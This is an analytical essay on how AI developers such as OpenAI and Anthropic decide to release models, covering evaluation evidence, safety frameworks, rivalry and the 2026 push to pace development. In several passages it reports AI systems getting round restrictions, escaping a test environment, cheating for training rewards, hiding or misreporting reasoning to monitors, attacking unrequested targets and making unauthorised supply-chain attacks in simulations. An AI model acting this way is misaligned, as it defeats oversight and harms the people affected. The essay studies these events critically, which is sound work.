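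Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its own past. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, starting with a smaller version, which was already a way of learning from successive releases. If he is right, a developer can be very cautious and still learn by releasing models. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought the post subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer that reasoned this way would be following a particularly strict form of Keynes's convention, since even good evidence of a change might not be enough to stop a release.

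### What happened with a long-running model

One case shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored its use. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior.

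OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. When the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

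The case supports the claim that some problems appear only in use. It counts against the claim that each model is a good guide to the next, because the new model's behaviour was surprising given that of earlier models. OpenAI could correct the failure because only its own staff had access to the model and the company could withdraw it. It could not have withdrawn published weights.

Several weeks without a serious failure are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If a model completes *n* independent sessions without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 sessions that limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million sessions. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions there were. The calculation also assumes that later sessions will resemble earlier ones, and that assumption had just failed.

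OpenAI concludes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. It therefore recommends starting with limited access, watching closely and being ready to pause. This approach largely gives up the first assumption, that the model will behave in use as it did in tests, and relies more on the fourth, that safeguards will keep working. If the monitor misses a new kind of behaviour or detects it too late, the earlier tests cannot make up for it.

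The EU's Code requires developers to defend the first assumption. Under the European Commission's definitions, a good evaluation must be a fair proxy for behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. The developer still has to judge whether those differences matter, but others can then see that judgement.

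### What people can already get elsewhere

How much danger a release adds depends on what the release is compared with. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. The test takes scale, cost and who causes the harm into account, so an attack that a few specialists could already carry out in 2021 still counts as new if a model would let many novices do it.

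Because OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, the gap between models and the tools of that year grows as models improve, and releasing more models cannot shrink it. Keynes's convention would instead hold present conditions constant. OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

For the August 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI added a comparison whose result changes as other models are released. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss further in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might, and measured the most dangerous version they could make. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with other companies' open-weight models. Because OpenAI could do little after publishing the weights, they put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what gpt-oss would add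 to existing technology.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

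OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But Wallace and colleagues found this for the version without the extra training or web browsing. The version retrained for biology was generally the most capable of the open-weight models they compared, but they had not retrained the other companies' models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability and that the marginal risk was small.

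This evidence is about the present, and the researchers acknowledge its limits. The results were noisy, most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and test scores may not capture everything that makes a model more useful to an attacker. Better software or more training data might also have produced a more dangerous version. This matters especially for open-weight models, because attackers can keep improving them.

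The comparison with other open-weight models assumes that the tools attackers already have will not become worse. This is more reliable than most assumptions that present conditions will last, because nobody can recall those models. But the comparison can't show that the existing tools are safe enough. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to the High or Critical level without any single release making a clear jump.

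Suppose, for example, that the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test and that models become dangerous at 70. If each new release scores 3 points more than the best model available, the tenth release reaches 70. Each developer in the series can truthfully say that it has added only 3 points. A developer that measured from the original 40 would find that the tenth release was 30 points higher. What happens to such a comparison over time therefore depends on the baseline:

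| Baseline | Where it appears | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI's frameworks | The baseline stays put, so the measured gap grows |
| Open-weight models already released | The gpt-oss study | The baseline rises, so each gap can stay small |
| A particular model judged to be below High | The comparison of gpt-oss with o3 | The baseline stays put until the developer chooses another model |
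| A safe reference model | The EU's Code | The baseline may rise if newer models become references |

Besides the moving baseline, OpenAI used its High level as a threshold, which doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a more capable model. According to the OpenAI model card, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High level in both areas even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach that level, and developers would probably need new ways to stop people from retraining them for harm.

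### Attackers and safeguards

To test a safeguard, a developer has to decide what kind of attacker it should withstand. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The European Commission defines non-state outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

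Tests need definite limits like these, but the limits don't account for attackers becoming more capable. If AI let each professional do the work of five, ten people could do the work of fifty. A system that withstood a group of ten one year might then fail the next year against a group with the same number of people and the same budget.

OpenAI and the European Commission both recognise that the balance between attack and defence can shift. The Commission lists this balance as a possible source of risk, along with the number, ability and motives of attackers. OpenAI's framework explains its High level for cyberattacks partly by the concern that a capable model could upset the current balance. OpenAI thus identifies the release itself as a possible cause of change, rather than assuming that attackers will stay as they are.

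OpenAI's plans for safeguards rely more on future releases resembling past ones. The company expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones and little new stress-testing. It mentions how often people found jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its refusals) in past releases as possible evidence that safeguards work. Its standard is that safeguards should deal with all plausible *known* ways of causing severe harm, which leaves out methods that nobody has discovered. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same problem for safety cases, which can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

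Reusing safeguards is sensible when little has changed, and retesting every filter from the beginning would take time away from looking for new weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges. OpenAI also plans to keep attacking its own safeguards so that it can find such evidence before an outsider does. The less it looks, the more closely it follows Keynes's convention of assuming that present conditions will last without a specific reason to expect change. If it waited for reports of failure, it would be following that convention almost exactly.

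A developer that knows its assumptions may fail can leave a safety margin, just as engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin the Code requires should allow for abilities that appear after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and attackers who get past the safeguards. They found that developers often leave such margins out, and developers who do so act as if conditions will stay close to what they measured.

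OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month after that finding, promised more than this. It says OpenAI uses safety margins, though it doesn't give their size. In its example, OpenAI treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule reverses Keynes's burden of proof, since the company acts on the possibility of a change without waiting for a specific reason to expect one.

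When OpenAI accepts a model's risk under this framework, it must also record why, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. The Keynesian convention has no such requirement. OpenAI might record, for instance, that the argument fails if a new jailbreak gets past the filter more than 1% of the time. A vague condition, such as "if circumstances change", would satisfy the wording of the requirement but give no indication of when to stop.

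The Code goes further by requiring developers to look ahead. Under its text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks, particularly where science can't yet support a complete assessment. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Extrapolation still assumes that the trend will continue, and it may speed up or slow down. But a developer that expects to reach the next tier in a year has a reason to start building safeguards now, before it has specific concerns about any model.

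## Reliance on prevailing opinion and on other developers

A developer can extrapolate a trend only if it has something to measure. When its tests no longer produce useful results, it may ask people what they think or look at what its rivals are doing. Keynes expected people who can't calculate the probabilities to do both, though either can also be a sensible way to gather evidence.

### Asking the staff

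One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerned a model that could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. By February 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule the ability out. In the model's system card, the safety report published with a release, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought that three months of work on the model's supporting software could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

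Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence). A bigger problem is that they worked for the same company and had probably discussed the model with one another. If the errors in any two people's opinions had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 16 opinions would be about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. The staff also had a stake in the answer, since a "yes" could have led to stricter safeguards and delayed a product. Nothing suggests that this swayed anyone, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

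People who work with a model every day learn things about it that no test measures, so their opinion of its safety is better evidence than a general belief in the industry that such models are safe.

The question was also narrow, because a model can speed up research long before it can replace a person. Business Standard reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and its engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. A researcher could honestly answer that the model can't replace a colleague and still expect it to double the whole laboratory's speed.

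Anthropic has since begun to let outsiders judge its work too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed it to "embedded evaluators" from independent organisations such as METR. They are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its models and training methods. Such evaluators have less reason than staff to want a particular answer. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers appear to be giving them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

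In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, though people who talk to a reporter are not a random sample. It doesn't contradict the earlier survey, which asked a different question about a different model. But if a developer counts its employees' confidence as a reason to release a model, it should also take their doubts into account.

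Mills's sources also gave reasons for these doubts. They described models that had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Other researchers could test those claims if they had access to the models.

### Rules about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case in which another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less of it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, which in practice would mean relaxing them. It sets three conditions:

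- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

A rival's release alone is therefore not enough for OpenAI to relax its safeguards. Unlike Keynes's conformist, the company also has to consider how that release affects the danger.

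That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so once a rival has supplied one, OpenAI's filters may stop few attackers. If the danger is that a model acts harmfully by itself, the rival's model adds to the danger from OpenAI's. Two models that each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would together have about a 2 in 1,000 chance.

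The requirement to stay more protective than the rival could still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 90 and the rival's 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet the requirement. If another developer then released a model with safeguards that scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent these reductions, and OpenAI would have to judge whether it met that condition without a reliable probability estimate.

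Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected initial reactions to the rule in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke of an accelerating race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The rule alone doesn't show that, because it describes what OpenAI might do, not why it released any particular model. Outsiders should at least be able to tell if OpenAI uses the rule, since the company has promised to announce when it does.

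Rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

Anthropic made a larger concession to competition in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

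A developer can reasonably argue that if it pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the world may end up no safer. But every developer can make this argument about the others. A company that therefore pauses only while it is ahead can pause for about as long as its lead lasts. If it leads by three months and needs six to make a model safe, its lead will run out halfway through. If all developers followed this rule, only the leader could ever pause, and if two were tied for the lead, neither would pause.

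### A game between two developers

A developer that releases a model because others do might be following a convention or acting in its own interest. A simple game shows how these explanations are related. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a model or release it. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

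If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, and gets 4 instead of 3. If B releases, A does best to release, and gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B. The outcomes in which both hold back or both release are stable because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the outcome in which they hold back, but they can remain in the one in which they release.

What A should do depends on what it expects of B. Let *q* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 4*q* to A, and releasing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better if

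4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3

So if each developer is only 60% sure that the other will hold back, both release, although both would prefer that neither did. More competitors make it harder to be sure enough. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and a release by any one of them would defeat the purpose of A's restraint. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds that A needs.

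Suppose instead that a developer gets 5 rather than 3 for releasing alone, perhaps because it wins most of the customers. Whatever B does, A then does better by releasing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B releases. The only stable outcome is for both to release. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which A would release even if it were certain that B would hold back.

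A developer in either game may care only about its own payoff. In the first game, such a developer does best by doing what it expects the other developer to do, so release can persist as a convention. In the second, it would release even if nobody else did, so citing its rivals' releases as the reason would only be an excuse.

The payoff for releasing alone determines which game it is. When that payoff, *t*, is below 4, holding back is better if *q* is greater than 2/(6 − *t*). At 3.5, the developer has to be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back. Above 4, releasing is better even if the other is certain to hold back. Evidence that would help distinguish the two games includes how many customers a developer gains by releasing first, how long it keeps them, and what it does when it has good evidence that its rivals are holding back. The first game describes it better if it holds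 back too, and the second if it releases to get ahead.

In the first game, developers mainly need a way to verify that the others are holding back. In the second, they also need a penalty for releasing. A fine of 1.5 would give the second game two stable outcomes, and holding back would be the better choice when *q* is above 1/2. A fine of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer did.

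Both companies' recent proposals contain parts of this reasoning. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay that called for shared standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is the problem in the first game. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say who would verify compliance or what the consequence of breaking the agreement would be.

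Amodei published his own proposal a few hours earlier. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release. This approach could work in either game. Neither proposal proves what its backers would do if they were sure their rivals would hold back, because a company gives up much less by asking for common rules than by holding back alone.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 comes closer to a test. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, repeats this claim without disputing it. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Neither game predicts this with the payoffs above, unless Anthropic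 also valued safety for its own sake or feared the consequences to itself of a harmful release.

### The turn towards pacing in autumn 2026

Keynes thought that beliefs people hold because others hold them can change suddenly. In autumn 2026, the leaders of several competing developers began to call for slower progress within a few months of one another. This episode is a good case for testing his prediction.

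Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. By "pacing" he meant slowing the growth of AI's abilities, without stopping it, enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

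After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, his rivals responded quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A second Outlook India article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

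On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed setting common limits based partly on models' perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next piece an average probability (geometric mean) of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

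Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI better. His proposal is the reverse of Keynes's persistence assumption, since developers would prepare for a change nobody can yet describe.

The measure has a flaw that could favour some companies over others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, so a naive limit of 0.75 would stop only the second model. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing developers is difficult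 and proposed using other measurements as well. Publishing the figures also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, which is some evidence that the proposal was not purely self-serving.

The Axios report on worried staff came two days later. On 30 November, Amodei announced new restrictions at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay.

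#### Imitation or new evidence

Some of this looks like imitation. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators almost immediately after Anthropic did, and Amodei has said he hopes other companies will copy Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he encourages this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

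Thezvi worries that this can set off a cascade. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think Anthropic likes to hear it, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. This resembles Keynes's newspaper competition, in which readers choose the faces they expect others to choose. Practices can spread this way whether or not they are useful.

The order of events suggests that imitation played a smaller part in the change of opinion itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training that month after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff and wanted to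 coordinate it with rivals. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the commentator Andrew Curran dates the shift among people he knows at AI companies to June and attributes it to what they saw in internal tests. His account is personal and unconfirmed, but it fits the other dates.

The companies had also seen similar evidence. Amodei reported less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry, so Anthropic had reason to worry without relying on OpenAI's judgment. Shared evidence therefore seems to explain the growing concern better than imitation does, though imitation may explain why the companies chose the same remedy.

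A Keynesian shift should also be larger than the evidence justifies, but the companies' actions show little sign of that. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. OpenAI did more to slow down. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

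The size of Anthropic's restrictions is also in dispute. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay applies only to the main training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

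Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. If Häggström is right about the danger, the companies underreacted to the evidence.

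Keynes's account can also explain an underreaction, since people who trust a convention tend to play down early warnings. But if it fits both too much change and too little, the autumn's events can't support it much. It also makes a more specific prediction, that developers with different models would adopt the same restriction without good reason. Only the embedded evaluators fit that prediction at all well, and even there Amodei gave the reason that outsiders need a way to verify what companies promise.

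#### Commercial motives

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) offers commercial self-interest as an explanation for Amodei's call for all developers to slow down. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leader has an obvious interest in rules that make it harder to catch up. Amodei himself argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

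Anthropic's share sale also makes its later announcements harder to interpret. Tech Trenches notes that the company disclosed the training delay to investors in a filing on 26 October, as a risk that could slow its progress relative to competitors. After its shares began trading on 19 November, it presented the same delay as an example of responsible conduct. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date, but the delay was probably real, because a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences.

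The rivals have continued to attack one another. In late November, Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta suggested that Anthropic was too willing to let AI take over human decisions. Business Standard reports that Amodei dismissed some of his competitors' statements as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Companies can agree in public that AI needs limits while each argues for limits that suit its own business.

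Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if its security work isn't good enough by January. If it does so while Google and OpenAI keep releasing more capable models, imitation could not explain the decision, and commercial interest could explain it only if Anthropic expected the delay to prevent a larger loss. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because they can't tell whether it finished the security work or resumed only to avoid falling behind.

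## Capability thresholds and other rules of thumb

If Anthropic extends its training delay because its security work isn't good enough, it will have to judge that work but won't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Capability thresholds apply the same idea to releases. A developer decides in advance to apply safeguard Y if tests show a model has ability X, however likely it thinks the harm is. This is a rule of thumb rather than a convention, because a company could follow it even if it had no competitors.

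Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can carry out a whole cyber operation by itself against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft. It must also guard against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders, and against harmful actions by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. Two analysts can follow this rule even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 1,000, because they only have to agree on what the model can do, which they can test.

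The decision still depends partly on probability, because once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, calls the High standard very vague and finds it unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

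### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can wait to apply safeguards until tests show that the model is dangerous, or it can apply them unless tests rule out the danger.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it would solve more than half of all tasks of a certain kind, and tests the model on 20 of them. Using a 95% confidence interval, the developer needs a score of at least 15 to show that the true success rate is above half, and a score of 5 or less to rule that out.

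| Score on 20 tasks | Act once danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| 6 to 14 | No extra safeguards | Safeguards |
| 15 to 20 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

With 200 tasks, the unclear range would run from 87 to 113, which is much narrower as a percentage of the tasks. A small or poor test will rarely prove that a model is dangerous, so a developer that waits for proof of danger benefits from knowing less. If the developer must instead rule danger out, uncertainty will lead it to use safeguards it may not need, and it can avoid this only by testing more.

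Requiring the developer to rule out danger shifts the burden of proof from critics to the developer. Under Keynes's convention, a critic has to find evidence that something has changed.

The rule also needs a standard of proof, since nobody can rule out a danger completely. Taken literally, it would require the strongest safeguards even for a spelling checker. The interval in the example accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. The model might also do badly on purpose, or attackers might get more out of it than the testers did, and testing it on 2,000 tasks would not solve either problem.

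### Precautionary classifications

Anthropic applied the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic (2025) explained that it had not established that the model needed this level, but could not clearly rule out the need as it had for every earlier model. In one small trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with the model's help scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%.

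The rule didn't require stricter protections in every case. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level up and released a smaller model, Sonnet 4, under its older protections.

OpenAI reasoned in the same way in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had begun strengthening its biology safeguards in June 2025, when its models were still approaching the High level. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

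These decisions show that developers act on the possibility of danger. But in each case the company released its model, so the decisions are weak evidence that it would follow its rule if that meant giving up a product. No one can check whether the precautions were necessary, because we would expect no catastrophe whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

### Astra and the duty to halt

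The Critical level was a harder test of the rule because OpenAI's framework demands more there. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It restricted the model's network access and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing a model of its own because of the model's cyber abilities.

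Further tests confirmed the suspicion within four weeks, so acting before the evidence was complete turned out to be right in this case. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system to gain full control. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical that day and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

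Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, applied to this decision. The 1 September announcement links its mention of the framework to OpenAI's post about that version, and it defines Critical in almost the same words as Version 2. The revision that OpenAI announced in August does not appear among the posts from 7 October to 9 November in *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements.

| What Version 2 requires or expects | What OpenAI did |
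|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some training, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development and before release | Declared on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so for release |
| A revised framework before any model reaches Critical | Began a revision but named Astra Critical before publishing it |

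OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but never halted all development. It attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the threshold. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical, it restarted the large run it had paused.

OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt begins only when it finds that a model is Critical, and ends as soon as it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. By 1 September it had said that those safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If those requirements count as a Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending the duty by the time the duty applied.

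That reading is possible but generous. OpenAI described what its safeguards were meant to do but didn't say how well they had to perform to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra met a standard or OpenAI simply judged it good enough. Most people who read "halt further development" would probably expect more than a partial pause. OpenAI did change what it did because of the threshold, but it decided how much to change.

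### The evidence behind Astra's release

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone with ten attempts would get past Astra's refusals about 59% of the time. This shows how much the release depends on Astra's other protections, which include filters, monitoring and tighter rules for suspicious accounts. Because of those protections, the 59% figure is not the chance of a successful attack.

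The evidence on Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted targets that a model could attack instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to make unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on.

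Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. The results show that a verdict on a model's behaviour can depend a lot on who designs the test.

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of OpenAI's Astra would review code for weaknesses but would not write programs that exploit them. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI admitted that these restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

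The restriction may have cost OpenAI money, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A complete halt would have cost it more. Sam Altman also favored wide access because he did not think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). His argument is about who should benefit from AI and is not evidence that Astra was safe.

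Astra's uses also changed after the release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Version 2 calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people use a model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI has to decide which changes are that significant.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

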